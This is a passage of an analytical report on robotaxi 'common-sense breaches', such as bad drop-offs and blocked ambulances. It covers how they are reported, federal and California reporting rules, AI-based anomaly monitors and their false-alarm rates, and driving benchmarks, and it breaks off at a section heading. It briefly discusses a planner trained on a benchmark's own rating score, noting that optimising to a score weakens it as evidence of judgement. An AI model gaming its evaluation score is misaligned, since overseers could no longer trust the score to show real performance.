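*When Stopping Fails*, published in June 2026, lists this case among eleven incidents from 2022 onwards. Tandon and colleagues took the incidents from news reports, documents from San Francisco officials and a 2024 California legislative hearing, which was the source for five of them. They don't explain how they chose the incidents, and they acknowledge that the list is a small sample, so it can't show which failures are most common.

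The list is also broader than the paper's title suggests. Six entries concern robotaxis that stopped abruptly or in the wrong place, including some that blocked emergency vehicles. Another concerns a food delivery robot that got in the way of a fire engine. The other four are at least partly about cars that moved when they shouldn't have, for example by driving through an emergency scene or away from police officers. One of these is the Cruise collision, in which Koopman's timeline shows that the car made the woman's injuries worse by pulling over. Tandon and colleagues blame its sudden stop instead.

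Each incident is classified as a failure of perception, planning or control, or some combination. The Austin ambulance case, for example, is classified as a failure of both perception and planning. These labels help decide which engineers should look at a problem first, but brief public descriptions are weak evidence of what went wrong inside the software. A car might block an ambulance because it didn't detect the siren, or because it detected the siren but had no safe path out of the way.

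Tandon and colleagues propose that people at the scene should be able to help the car. Perception software would recognise an officer's gestures and estimate how likely the person was to have authority to direct traffic. The planner would use that estimate when deciding whether to depart from its normal rules. It would also accept spoken instructions such as "pull over here", after checking that they were feasible, lawful and safe. If that wasn't enough, remote staff could give advice or, in some designs, drive the car themselves.

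Some of this is realistic. One cited system recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds to decide. But its developers tested it under controlled conditions with a limited set of standard gestures, and it is unclear how well it would work in smoke or when a fire engine hides half of the officer. Estimating whether a person has the authority to direct traffic also matters, because otherwise anyone in a bright jacket could divert a robotaxi from its route.

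In the Austin case, it would probably have saved time if a paramedic could have waved the car out of the way. Gestures are less useful when many cars stop at once. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road. Koopman and Widen describe a mass stranding that was attributed to a nearby concert overloading the mobile phone network. Remote staff can't guide a car that has lost its connection, and an earthquake could disconnect a whole fleet when emergency crews most need the streets. A car that loses its connection but can still drive safely should therefore move out of the way before it stops.

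## How people find and report breaches

The ambulance crew that a robotaxi obstructed in Austin almost certainly noticed, but a passenger who gets soaked because the car stopped a few metres short of a hotel canopy may be the only person who knows that anything went wrong. Unless that passenger complains, the company's records show an ordinary completed trip.

### Ratings, comments and calls to support

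Passengers are well placed to notice a bad stop or a strange detour. Waymo (2021) reported that its riders comment on pick-ups, drop-offs and routes, and that its team reviews all this feedback. A low rating without a comment is much less useful, because the cause could be the stop, the route or a dirty seat.

Riders can also phone, message or email Waymo's Rider Support, or press a button in the car. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0002* (2024), which contains an earlier version of its passenger safety plan, agents typically answer calls and chats within a minute, and every contact produces a case record. Waymo sorts these records by type of problem to look for trends. Agents pass complaints that need more investigation to a team drawn from several departments.

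Waymo can spot a trend only if its agents file similar complaints together. The categories it gives as examples include account setup, promotions and needing more time at pick-up. One agent might file the soaked passenger's complaint under drop-offs, while another might treat it as a refund request. In either case, an engineer who later searched for stops where the car failed to account for the weather could easily miss it.

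Riders don't notice every breach. Someone looking at a phone may not see the car cut off a cyclist, and a visitor to the city can't tell a foolish detour from a sensible one. Others notice a breach but don't bother to complain, especially once the ride is over.

### How 2,000 breaches become 50 useful comments

Much of the information about breaches can be lost this way. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 trip in 500 contains a breach. A million trips, which Waymo completes in less than two weeks, would then contain 2,000 breaches. If 5% of the affected riders comment, the company receives 100 comments. If half of those explain what went wrong, engineers have 50 they can use.

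It is tempting to work backwards from the comments to the number of breaches, but the calculation has two unknowns:

comments = trips × breach rate × share of affected riders who comment

The company knows how many trips it ran and how many comments it received. It doesn't know the other two numbers, and very different combinations of them produce the same 100 comments per million trips:

| Breach rate | Breaches per million trips | Share of affected riders who comment | Comments |
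|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 500 | 20% | 100 |
| 1 in 500 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |

Comments can't reliably show which problem is most common, either. Suppose that 1,800 of the 2,000 breaches are badly chosen drop-offs and 200 are frightening manoeuvres. If 3% of riders comment on the drop-offs and 23% on the manoeuvres, the company gets 54 comments about drop-offs and 46 about manoeuvres. The two problems look about equally common, although bad drop-offs happen nine times as often.

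Some complaints will also be about cars that did nothing wrong. If 1 in 1,000 of the other 998,000 riders complains about a stop or detour that was sensible, the company gets about 1,000 extra complaints. Only about one complaint in eleven then concerns a real breach.

A company could get a better estimate of the breach rate by surveying randomly chosen riders. If it asked 10,000 of them whether the car had done anything obviously wrong, and the breach rate was 1 in 500, about 20 would say yes, though random variation would usually put the number anywhere from 11 to 29. This would work only if most people replied, since riders who had a bad trip are probably more likely to answer. Someone would also have to check the answers against the trip records, and the survey would still miss breaches that riders hadn't noticed.

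### Records from remote assistance

Remote staff can learn about a problem without waiting for a complaint. Under Waymo's 2024 plan, the car alerts them when its software detects a possible collision or another interruption to the trip. They then use the car's camera feeds and other signals to work out the cause. An engineer can learn more from those images than from what a rider remembers the next day.

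But the car at the hotel detects no problem, so it never alerts anyone. The records also include many sensible requests. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of breaches.

A fall in requests for help would also be hard to interpret. Waymo told ABC15, a television station, that its system now needs less help because it can resolve more ambiguous situations by itself. That is an improvement if the system resolves them correctly, but requests would also fall if it had only become more confident, and the cars would then make more mistakes.

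### Complaints from people outside the car

Residents see breaches that passengers miss, such as a car blocking a bus behind it. They can complain through a form on Waymo's website, but unlike passengers, they have no trip record for Waymo to look up, so they have to identify the car by the place and time.

People who see a breach may also complain to the city, post a video or do nothing, so the evidence is scattered. In January 2023, a spokesperson for San Francisco's county transportation authority said the agency was still learning about blocked lanes from news reports and social media, according to Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023). The agency had already met Cruise to discuss the problem.

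Emergency services keep more systematic records, but a call about a robotaxi isn't always about its driving. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) reports that Ditto Kasendar was riding home when Los Angeles firefighters opened the door and asked if he was all right. A call like this takes up a fire crew's time even if the car has driven perfectly.

Counts of obstructed emergency vehicles are also hard to interpret because there are no comparable statistics for human drivers. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* points out this gap and notes that Waymo's and Cruise's cars behaved well in the vast majority of their encounters with ambulances and fire engines. Two emergency doctors told the newsletter that human drivers get in the way of ambulances fairly often. The San Francisco fire department's 74 incidents therefore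 can't establish that robotaxis obstruct emergency vehicles more than human drivers do, though each incident is still worth investigating.

Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" for an alleged traffic violation, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). These notices should help with illegal turns and blocked junctions, but an officer who saw the hotel guest get soaked would have no reason to issue one, because the stop was legal.

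### Which events companies must report to the federal regulator

The main federal source of data is an order that requires companies to report certain crashes to NHTSA. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), runs for three years from April 2025. It defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A crash is reportable only if the driving system was on at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and when it ended.

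Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, a vehicle needs towing, or any vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. They have until the middle of the following month to report less serious crashes if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, they need to report a crash only if the robotaxi struck something or no other vehicle was involved.

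Applied to some invented events on a public road, the rules give these results:

| Event | Must the company report it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A passenger gets soaked walking to a hotel | No | No impact |
| A robotaxi holds up an ambulance for ten minutes | No | No impact |
| A robotaxi stops for a plastic bag and another car bumps it, causing $600 of damage | No | Under $1,000, and the other car did the striking |
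| The same bump causes $2,000 of damage | Yes, the following month | Over $1,000 |
| A robotaxi scrapes a bollard, causing $200 of damage | Yes, the following month | No other vehicle involved |
| A robotaxi knocks over a cyclist | Yes, within five days | It struck a vulnerable road user |

The federal data include a scraped bollard but not a delayed ambulance or a passenger let out in the rain. A company could let passengers out in the rain any number of times without filing a report.

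The $1,000 threshold also excludes minor collisions caused by a robotaxi that stopped for no good reason. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency wanted to filter out many incidents in which another vehicle had hit a stationary robotaxi, which makes sense when a careless driver hits one waiting at a red light. NHTSA recognises that a stationary automated car can contribute to a crash, and still requires reports of the more severe crashes of this kind.

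A customer's complaint, a news story or a lawsuit is enough to start NHTSA's deadline for reporting a crash, even if the company hasn't verified the report. If a rider calls support to say that the car hit a cyclist, the company can't wait for its own investigation to finish before reporting the crash.

The public can read the reports on NHTSA's website, with some information removed. Companies may ask to keep three things confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and all or part of the written account of what happened. Without that account, a reader may know that a robotaxi hit a parked van but not whether a common-sense breach preceded the crash.

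Even crash data need a lot of cleaning before anyone can calculate a rate. IIHS removed hundreds of redundant records from the reports for 2021 to 2024, along with incidents that weren't real crashes. It estimated that human drivers would probably have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. About half of all crashes in the United States go unreported, so under-reporting affects human drivers' records too.

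### California's 2026 rules

California's Department of Motor Vehicles finished new rules on 28 April 2026 that cover more than crashes. Companies must now report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A robotaxi that gets stuck in front of an ambulance could therefore appear in the state's data even if it hits nothing. The mileage figures should also let people calculate rates for companies that used to keep their mileage private.

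The car at the hotel still wouldn't appear. It braked gently, it could move, and its system worked as its engineers had designed it.

The rules also replace reports of disengagements, in which the driving system switches off or a test driver takes over. While drafting the rules, the California DMV argued in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* that the old approach produced too many reports of routine events with no bearing on safety. It preferred reports of drivers taking over because of a relevant system failure. The change should make the data easier to use. But if a test driver takes over because the car is about to stop in a silly place, that may no longer lead to a report, unless the department counts poor judgement as a system failure.

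The department can also ask a company for information about risky behaviour, traffic violations or other issues, as Covington notes. It first has to learn about the behaviour from somebody else. The state's Public Utilities Commission hasn't changed its separate requirements for robotaxi services, according to Inside Global Tech.

### Federal defect investigations

NHTSA can also investigate events that the crash order doesn't cover. It told commenters on the order that it also relies on consumer complaints and media reports. In 2024, it opened an investigation of Waymo based on 22 incidents, only 17 of which were crashes, according to Government Technology's *Feds Investigate Waymo Robotaxis After 22 Reported Incidents*. One concern was how the cars responded to traffic signals and similar devices.

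Later that month, NHTSA learned of nine more incidents, according to Namoi Valley Independent's *Safety probe uncovers more robotaxi incidents*. That raised the total by 41%. The increase shows how incomplete the first list was, but it doesn't show that the cars had become more dangerous, since people look harder for incidents once an investigation begins.

An NHTSA investigation starts with a preliminary evaluation of whether there is a problem. If there is, the agency does an engineering evaluation and then decides whether a recall is needed, according to The Drive's *Waymo under investigation for driverless car crashes and traffic violations*. NHTSA can demand data that ordinary crash reports leave out, including mileage, so an investigation is one of the best ways for people outside the company to find out why a car acted as it did. But NHTSA looks for safety defects, so it has little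 reason to investigate a car that gets its passengers wet or takes a pointless detour.

### What journalists and researchers find

Reporters can combine evidence that no single agency holds. Maxwell's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) summarises an investigation of Waymo that CNN published in June 2026. CNN reviewed government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and social media videos. These sources together documented hundreds of incidents in which Waymos allegedly entered construction zones, failed to yield to pedestrians, got in the way of emergency crews or drove into flooded streets.

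Many of the complaints came from San Francisco, where residents described close calls with cyclists, schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. In one of the flooding incidents, a passenger escaped through the car's window. Officials told CNN that police officers were often called out to stalled cars. Waymo staff had also asked for welfare checks on passengers who didn't get out, some of whom were drunk and asleep.

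Waymo replied that these incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, and that it had more than halved the number of emergency calls it made about passengers. Hundreds of incidents would be very few for a fleet of this size, but CNN could count only recorded incidents, so the true fraction could be much higher. It could also be somewhat lower if some allegations were wrong, or if CNN counted an event twice because it appeared in both a lawsuit and a police report.

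The investigation is strong evidence that these problems recurred, but it doesn't reliably show how often. Maxwell's summary doesn't list badly chosen drop-offs as a kind of incident. People rarely film them, and they seldom lead to a police report.

Passengers' accounts can add details that help diagnose a breach. Elliot Slade, whose Waymo entered a freeway construction zone in May, said the car went through the cones and immediately sped up, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). If he is right, the car probably wasn't treating the area as a work zone, since it should have slowed down there.

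*Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, by S. Nordhoff of Delft University of Technology, analyses 325 comments that people sent to California's Public Utilities Commission between February 2020 and August 2023. The commission was considering whether to let robotaxi companies charge fares in San Francisco. Most commenters were pedestrians, cyclists or drivers who had encountered the cars, and only a few described riding in one.

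Nordhoff sorted the comments into themes and chose keywords for each. A program then counted a sentence towards a theme if it contained at least two of the theme's keywords. Out of 2,283 sentences, it found 76 about conflicts such as collisions and near misses, 76 about difficulty communicating with a driverless car, 52 about traffic and 26 about unpredictable behaviour.

The keyword search found no comments about illegal driving, yet the paper quotes five, including one from a person who had encountered a Cruise car that ran a stop sign. The search missed that comment because the sentence doesn't contain two of the chosen keywords. The quotations are therefore more useful than the counts, which can't show how common each complaint was even among the people who wrote in. The counts also can't show how often the cars misbehaved, since people with strong opinions are more likely to write to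 a regulator.

No theme is specifically about passengers being let out in the wrong place. The closest one covers access for people with disabilities, including getting in and out of the car. The gap isn't surprising, since so few of the commenters were passengers.

Interviews and field studies are better at finding such cases. Deng and He learned about the drop-off beside a 200-metre guardrail by talking to the rider, and Brown's team found awkward stops by watching videos frame by frame. These methods produce detailed accounts, but from few people, and publication can take months. By then, the company may have changed the software.

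Some breaches become public only because a passenger had somewhere to publish an account, which most passengers don't. *Regulating Robotaxis*, a law review article, mentions that one of its authors was in a Waymo that couldn't change lanes because the Waymo beside it didn't make room. There were more Waymos ahead and behind.

### Company review or public reporting?

Operators have a good case for reviewing most feedback themselves. They can match a complaint to the sensor data, which is often the only way to tell whether the car had a sensible reason for what it did. They can also act on a single comment without waiting for a pattern to appear in public data. After a video of a Waymo driving close to a man police were arresting went viral, the company said it learns from such unusual events, according to Scripps News' *Viral Waymo crashes put driverless cars in the spotlight*.

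Reporting every breach to a regulator would also take a lot of staff time. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes about two hours. At the invented rate of 1 breach in 500 trips, half a million trips a week would produce 52,000 reports a year, which would take 104,000 hours. NHTSA expects its whole current programme to take the industry 19,208 hours a year. It has declined to require reports of near misses, partly because of the burden, and a bill in Arizona that would have required them failed.

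The weakness of company review is that outsiders have to trust the company to decide which complaints are valid, how to classify them and whether a repair is worth the money. The company has a commercial reason to keep its passengers happy, but less reason to worry about a bus stuck behind one of its cars. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises the current federal order for dropping some reports and doing little about under-reporting by companies. The organisation wants mandatory reporting to continue. *Regulating Robotaxis* argues that fleet owners can cope with complex rules more easily than private motorists can.

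Cost is a good reason not to require a full report on every wet passenger, but it doesn't justify exempting companies from publishing totals. A company that already sorts its complaints could publish the number in each category alongside the number of trips, and let an independent reviewer check a random sample of complaints against the sensor data. The totals would still understate the problem, but the reviewer could find out whether the company was dismissing valid complaints, and could roughly estimate how many breaches went unreported by checking a sample of trips without complaints.

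NHTSA plans to turn its crash order into a permanent regulation, which may give the public another chance to comment on what companies should report. The federal government is also working on safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

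## Detecting and testing for breaches with software

People report only a small share of breaches. Software could in principle check every trip, but the fault checks that engineers normally build into a driving system are poorly suited to recognising breaches.

### Why ordinary fault checks miss breaches

An ordinary fault check looks for a malfunctioning component. It might detect a dead camera, conflicting camera and lidar positions for a van, or low-confidence output from an object detector. The car that stops short of the hotel canopy would pass all these checks, because every component is working as designed.

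*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes similar failures on the road. A truck carrying unlit traffic lights caused Tesla's driver-assistance system to switch itself off, and Teslas braked dangerously for pictures of stop signs on billboards. It is hard to blame the detector, because the objects really were traffic lights and stop signs, and the mistake was to treat them as instructions.

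Scenes like these are semantic anomalies, in which each part is familiar but the combination changes what the vehicle should do. The anomaly is in the scene, while a breach is something the car does, so either can occur without the other. A car that drives past the truck normally has handled an anomaly well, and a car can commit a breach at an ordinary hotel on a wet evening. Software that looks only for odd scenes will therefore flag some cars that are behaving sensibly and miss some that aren't.

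*Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that logic rules can correct perception errors, but here perception has made no error.

### Asking a language model about the scene

The monitor that Elhafsi and colleagues built works in three steps, and a complete system would add a fourth:

1. Twice a second, an object detector turns the camera image into a list of objects and their surroundings, such as a traffic light on a truck.
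2. A program inserts the list into a written request that asks whether anything in the scene could make the car behave wrongly or unsafely.
3. A language model reasons about the objects and classifies the scene as normal or anomalous.
4. An anomaly triggers a fallback, such as slowing down or asking remote staff for advice.

They tested the first three steps in CARLA, a driving simulator, using 69 scripted episodes. The monitor caught 92% of the 50 anomalies and wrongly flagged 22% of the ordinary observations. Two conventional detectors caught only 30% and 48%. One measured the object detector's uncertainty, and the other measured how unusual the image looked. The conventional methods are still useful for finding ordinary perception errors, of which the uncertainty detector caught 80% and the language model 9%.

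The 92% somewhat overstates performance, because a single alarm while the anomaly was in view counted as a success. At two checks a second, the 22% false alarm rate means one false alarm about every 2.3 seconds, which would be unbearable in a real car. Many false alarms came from the object detector, which sometimes described a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard. With perfect descriptions of the scene, the language model caught every anomaly and wrongly flagged 8% of ordinary observations.

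Delay was the next problem. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 took 19 seconds on average to reason through a scene. A car at 50 km/h covers about 260 metres in that time, so they added a fast check that determines when to use the slow model.

For the fast check, a small language model converts a description of the scene into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The system compares the current embedding *e* with stored embeddings *e*₁, *e*₂, … from uneventful trips. In its simplest form, the anomaly score is

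s = −max cos(e, eᵢ)

The cosine is close to 1 when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. A scene unlike anything in the store has a lower cosine with every stored embedding, which gives it a high score. The small model takes about 0.03 seconds. Sinha and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary scenes fall below it. The slow model examines only scenes that score above the threshold, and chooses between carrying on and one of the fallbacks.

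The planner has to keep the fallbacks available while the slow model runs. It calculates a path to each safe stopping place and requires all the paths to be the same for as long as the model might take. This usually makes the vehicle slow down. In San Antonio, such a planner could have kept the vehicle able to stop before the floodwater until the slow model finished.

In 500 simulated drone flights, the method always reached the fallback that the language model had chosen, while a planner that ignored the delay did so in 23% of flights. This is good evidence for the planning method, but the simulation allowed only 1.5 seconds for an answer. A 19-second wait would be much harder to plan around, especially in traffic.

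### Monitors from 2025 and 2026

Newer monitors use a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images and text and can describe or reason about a scene in words. This model replaces the separate object detector that caused many of the errors in early monitors.

Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, had a vision-language model describe the street, the signs and signals, the movable objects, and the weather and light before it judged the scene. With one of Google's Gemini models, this method caught 90% of anomalies, up from 62% with a plain yes-or-no question, but it took about 18 seconds per image. They then trained a much smaller model on photos that Gemini had labelled and people had checked. On 1,020 real photos, half of them anomalous, the smaller model caught 91% of the anomalies, and 97% of its alarms were correct. It took 0.08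 seconds per photo.

These are the best results of any monitor described here, but the training and test photos came from the same collection. A photo also can't show whether the car did anything wrong.

Results on video are worse. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision-language model that checks a scene in about half a second, down from 25 seconds. On 224 clips made for people practising for the British driving theory test, the model caught 51 of 66 hazards (77%) but also flagged 84 of 180 normal cases.

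Runwal and colleagues want at least 90% of hazards caught and at least 80% of alarms to be correct. They write that the system meets the second goal, but that result comes from still photos, 79% of which showed damaged roads. On video, only 38% of alarms were correct, and the system met neither goal. One method of compressing the model cut the share of hazards it caught on video to 11%, although the same method had given the best results on still photos. A company that compressed its monitor to save computing power could easily fail to notice that it now missed most hazards.

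*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to detecting breaches, because its monitor checks what the car does. A vision-language model is given a video clip that ends before the outcome, and outputs whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. Other software estimates how the car moved. The model then applies a fixed rule to decide whether the movement fits the expected action. If the car should have stopped, for example, slowing down isn't enough.

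That rule would flag the San Antonio car, provided the model had identified the water as a reason to stop. It would not flag the car at the hotel, because the model would predict a stop and the car did stop. With only four actions to compare, the rule can't distinguish a stop under the canopy from one 12 metres short of it.

Adejumo and colleagues wrote 112 scenarios, 42 of them based on documented incidents, and gave each a sensible and a foolish response. They tested the monitor on 235 AI-generated clips from 15 groups of scenarios. It caught 85 of 110 foolish responses (77%) and wrongly flagged 15 of 125 sensible ones. The same model caught only 54% when it judged the video in one step, but raised fewer false alarms.

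The monitor did worse than its average on failures to react to a real hazard, the errors most likely to hurt someone. In a version of the test where people had marked the moment of decision in each clip, it caught only 19 of 40 such failures, compared with 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a stop sign on a billboard.

All the footage was artificial, and the team chose the wording of its instructions using the same clips. In another of their experiments, a model they had trained was 94% accurate on new clips of familiar scenarios but about 74% accurate on unfamiliar ones, which is a reason to distrust high scores in this field generally. The high accuracy that Brusnicki and colleagues report could similarly fall on unfamiliar scenarios.

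Checking a clip typically took 47 seconds, which is far too slow to prevent a breach on the road but would be fast enough for reviewing recorded trips.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a much better monitor would raise mostly false alarms, because breaches are rare. Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 stops, of which 200 are breaches, and a monitor catches 95% of the breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the good stops. It raises 190 real alarms and 998 false ones (1% of 99,800), so only 16% of its alarms are real.

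Those rates are invented. The next table adds a more accurate monitor, also invented, and applies three sets of published rates to the same 100,000 stops. The table is only a rough guide because the researchers tested their monitors on road scenes, not passenger stops.

| Monitor | Breaches caught | Good stops flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
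| Invented | 95% | 1% | 190 | 998 | 16% |
| Invented, more accurate | 95% | 0.1% | 190 | about 100 | 66% |
| Brusnicki and colleagues | 91% | about 3% | 182 | about 3,000 | 6% |
| Adejumo and colleagues | 77% | 12% | 155 | about 12,000 | 1% |
| Runwal and colleagues | 77% | 47% | 155 | about 47,000 | 0.3% |

The photo monitor's alarms were 97% correct in its own test because half the photos were anomalous. With one breach in every 500 stops, only about 6% of its alarms would be correct. Catching more breaches would hardly raise that share. Even if the first invented monitor caught all 200 breaches, only 17% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting its false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise the share to 66%.

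Whether 16% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. If each alarm made the car move to another stopping place, the car would leave a good place about five times out of six. Sending the alarms to remote staff would be safer but expensive. At two stops per ride, staff would get about 2.4 alarms per 100 rides, in addition to the roughly 4 remote assistance stops per 100 rides that Waymo's cars already make in California.

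A rate of 16% is very useful for reviewing trips afterwards, because a reviewer would find a breach in about one alarm in six, compared with one in 500 stops chosen at random. Companies could therefore use a monitor to select trips for review well before it is reliable enough to influence the car.

A second check would remove many of the false alarms. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 171 real alarms and 50 false ones, so 77% are real. This optimistically assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. In the version of Adejumo and colleagues' test with marked decision moments, half the errors involved a single group of scenes with a painted mural. A similar model would quite possibly make the same mistake.

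Monitoring the whole drive is harder than monitoring stops. A monitor that checks the road twice a second makes 7,200 checks an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means 72 false alarms an hour. Runwal and colleagues suggest acting only after several alarms in a row. This would filter out momentary errors, but a mural that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger another half a second later.

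### Simulated scenes and question sets

Developers can also look for breaches before a car carries passengers. In simulation, they can repeat a dangerous scene as often as they like, and the car's own actions affect what happens next. For instance, when Elhafsi and colleagues tested their simulated car, the false traffic lights and stop signs made it stop in the middle of junctions and on freeways.

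Bench2Drive, a test that uses the same simulator, has 220 short routes. The planner GGDriver achieved a driving score of 72 out of 100 on it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GGDriver*, trained the planner without labelled objects or maps, so the score doesn't show how a commercial robotaxi would do. More generally, simulation can only test scenes that somebody has thought of.

Question sets use real driving instead. For *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 20,000 clips of rare situations, each 20 seconds long, from Motional's cars in several American cities. The test has 16,437 questions about distances, movement, driving decisions and the likely results of other actions. In the last group, a model has to classify an alternative action as safe, unsafe or merely worse than necessary, which is close to judging whether it would have been a breach.

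The answers aren't always obvious. An AI model drafted the labels for the alternative actions, and experts agreed with 76% of them before making corrections. The selection of clips may also leave out some of the most useful cases, because Huang and colleagues kept a clip only if something unusual had changed how the car drove. A clip in which the car ignored a hazard could therefore be excluded.

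*Drive-P2D* (2026), another question set, uses an AI evaluator to label errors in a model's reasoning, such as misjudging a distance or getting priorities wrong. These labels could help engineers decide what to fix. But a correct answer doesn't guarantee a sensible action, because the planner may not use it. Huang and colleagues partly address this problem by testing planning as well. They found that training on their explanations improved a model's planned paths even when the model didn't write out its reasoning.

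### Human ratings of planned paths

In *WOD-E2E* (2025), Xu, Lin and colleagues at Waymo have people judge the driving itself. Their public dataset has 4,021 segments, each 20 seconds long, showing situations that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving, including construction zones, animals and flooded roads. For 1,505 of the segments, a model receives only the first 12 seconds and has to predict a good path for the next 5.

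Trained raters compare three possible paths for each situation. Every path starts with 10 points. Raters take off 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency, with further deductions if several problems occur together.

A model's path earns the full rating of a rated path if it stays close enough to it. At 40 km/h or more, it may be up to 4 metres ahead or behind after 3 seconds and 7.2 metres after 5 seconds, with tighter limits to the side and at lower speeds. Outside these limits, the score falls quickly:

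score = rating × 0.1^(error ÷ limit − 1)

If the best path is rated 10 and the model is 4.8 metres behind it after 3 seconds, the error is 1.2 times the limit and the score is about 6.3. The final score uses the best match among the three paths, averages the results at 3 and 5 seconds, and can't go below 4. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* explains that the leaderboard then averages these scores across 11 scenario types.

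Early entries scored about 7.5 to 8.0. *DriveMA* (2026) reports 8.079, and Sun and colleagues reached 8.110 in November 2026. The highest published score is 8.135, from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026), which adjusts how strongly a model's written reasoning influences its path. *Poutine* (2025) found that the paths the recorded vehicles actually drove scored 8.13 on validation scenes. The best models now seem to score about as well as the original driving, although the validation scenes are different from the hidden test scenes.

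A model with a high average score may still do foolish things often. A model that scored 9 in 82% of scenes and 4 in the rest would average 8.1, the same as one that scored 8.1 every time. The minimum score of 4 also makes bad mistakes look milder than they are. Xu and colleagues show a model that gets 4 points for turning right when all three rated paths turn left. The smaller of two *DriveMA* models scored about 7.25 on a group of especially difficult scenes that Waymo selected by hand.

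The distance limits can also be too loose. A path that ends 7 metres beyond the ideal stopping point may get full marks, but at the edge of a flood those 7 metres could put the car in the water. A 5-second path is too short to capture breaches such as a ten-minute standoff between two robotaxis or eight laps of a car park.

### Do the tests cover passengers?

Waymo's public test covers driving but not passenger service. None of its 11 scenario types is about pick-up or drop-off, and none of its five rating criteria mentions the passenger. The only route information a model gets is whether to go left, right or straight on. Neither the model nor the raters are given the door the passenger wants, so the test can't penalise a stop on the wrong side of a fence.

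The same method could work for stops. Raters could compare three stopping places after seeing the requested entrance, the weather and the walk from each place to the door. Some of the scenes could come from rider complaints. Ordinary passengers should do at least part of the rating, since trained raters using a fixed list of deductions may overlook something that any passenger would find absurd. Robotaxi companies may already run tests like this privately.

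### Measuring common sense during routine driving

Raichelgauz wants to measure common sense in ordinary driving too, since most driving contains no rare scenes. Crash rates and disengagements reveal a problem only after the system has failed, so Raichelgauz proposes scoring the system continuously on whether it anticipates, for example, that a child near the kerb may run into the street or that a parked truck may hide a pedestrian.

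Raichelgauz founded and runs Autobrains, which develops driving software and could profit if the industry decided that its rivals lacked common sense. The article contains no formula or data. The idea is still worth taking seriously, because waiting for rare failures is a slow and dangerous way to find out whether a system has good judgement.

Engineers can't observe understanding directly, so they would have to score behaviour or the system's internal predictions. For example, they might measure how much a car slows beside a parked truck. But a car that slowed for every truck would score well without any judgement, so the score would also have to penalise slowing where the car has a clear view.

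Most importantly, the score would have to predict future breaches. A company could score two versions of its software during routine driving, then count the breaches in each version's next 100,000 trips. Reviewers would judge the trips without knowing the scores. If the lower-scoring version had 200 breaches and the other had 160, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 30. Several such results would be good evidence that the score works, particularly if it predicted breaches better than a simpler measure such as hard braking. But reviewing that many trips would be expensive, and the monitors that could reduce the work miss some breaches.

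The method is much weaker for rare and dangerous breaches. If one version drove into floodwater five times and the other three, nobody could tell whether the score had predicted the difference. A score that predicts poor drop-offs might also be of little use for predicting whether a vehicle will drive into floodwater.

A score can also become less useful once developers train for it. Xu and colleagues report that *Poutine* used Waymo's rating score as the reward in training, and that this worked better than rewarding closeness to the recorded path. This is a sensible way to improve a planner, but it makes the score weaker evidence of good judgement in situations the raters never considered. An outside body could reduce the problem by keeping some of the scored situations secret and replacing them regularly.

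All of Raichelgauz's examples concern other road users or the state of the road. A score based only on them could improve while drop-offs got worse, so it would also need to cover where passengers get out.

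## How breaches are corrected

Waymo's flood restrictions were quick to impose but didn't improve how its cars make decisions. Four other remedies for common-sense breaches are meant to do that.

| Remedy | What changes | Breaches it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Engineers state what the car should normally do, and when it shouldn't | Known situations with a clear sign, such as a row of cones |
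| Learning from feedback | The planner gains a cost it lacked | Frequent, mild harms, such as splashed pedestrians |
| Reasoning in words | A model describes the scene before choosing a path | Unfamiliar combinations of familiar things |
| A say for the passenger | The rider redirects the car or asks for a reason | Misjudged purposes, such as stopping at the wrong door |

### Written rules with exceptions

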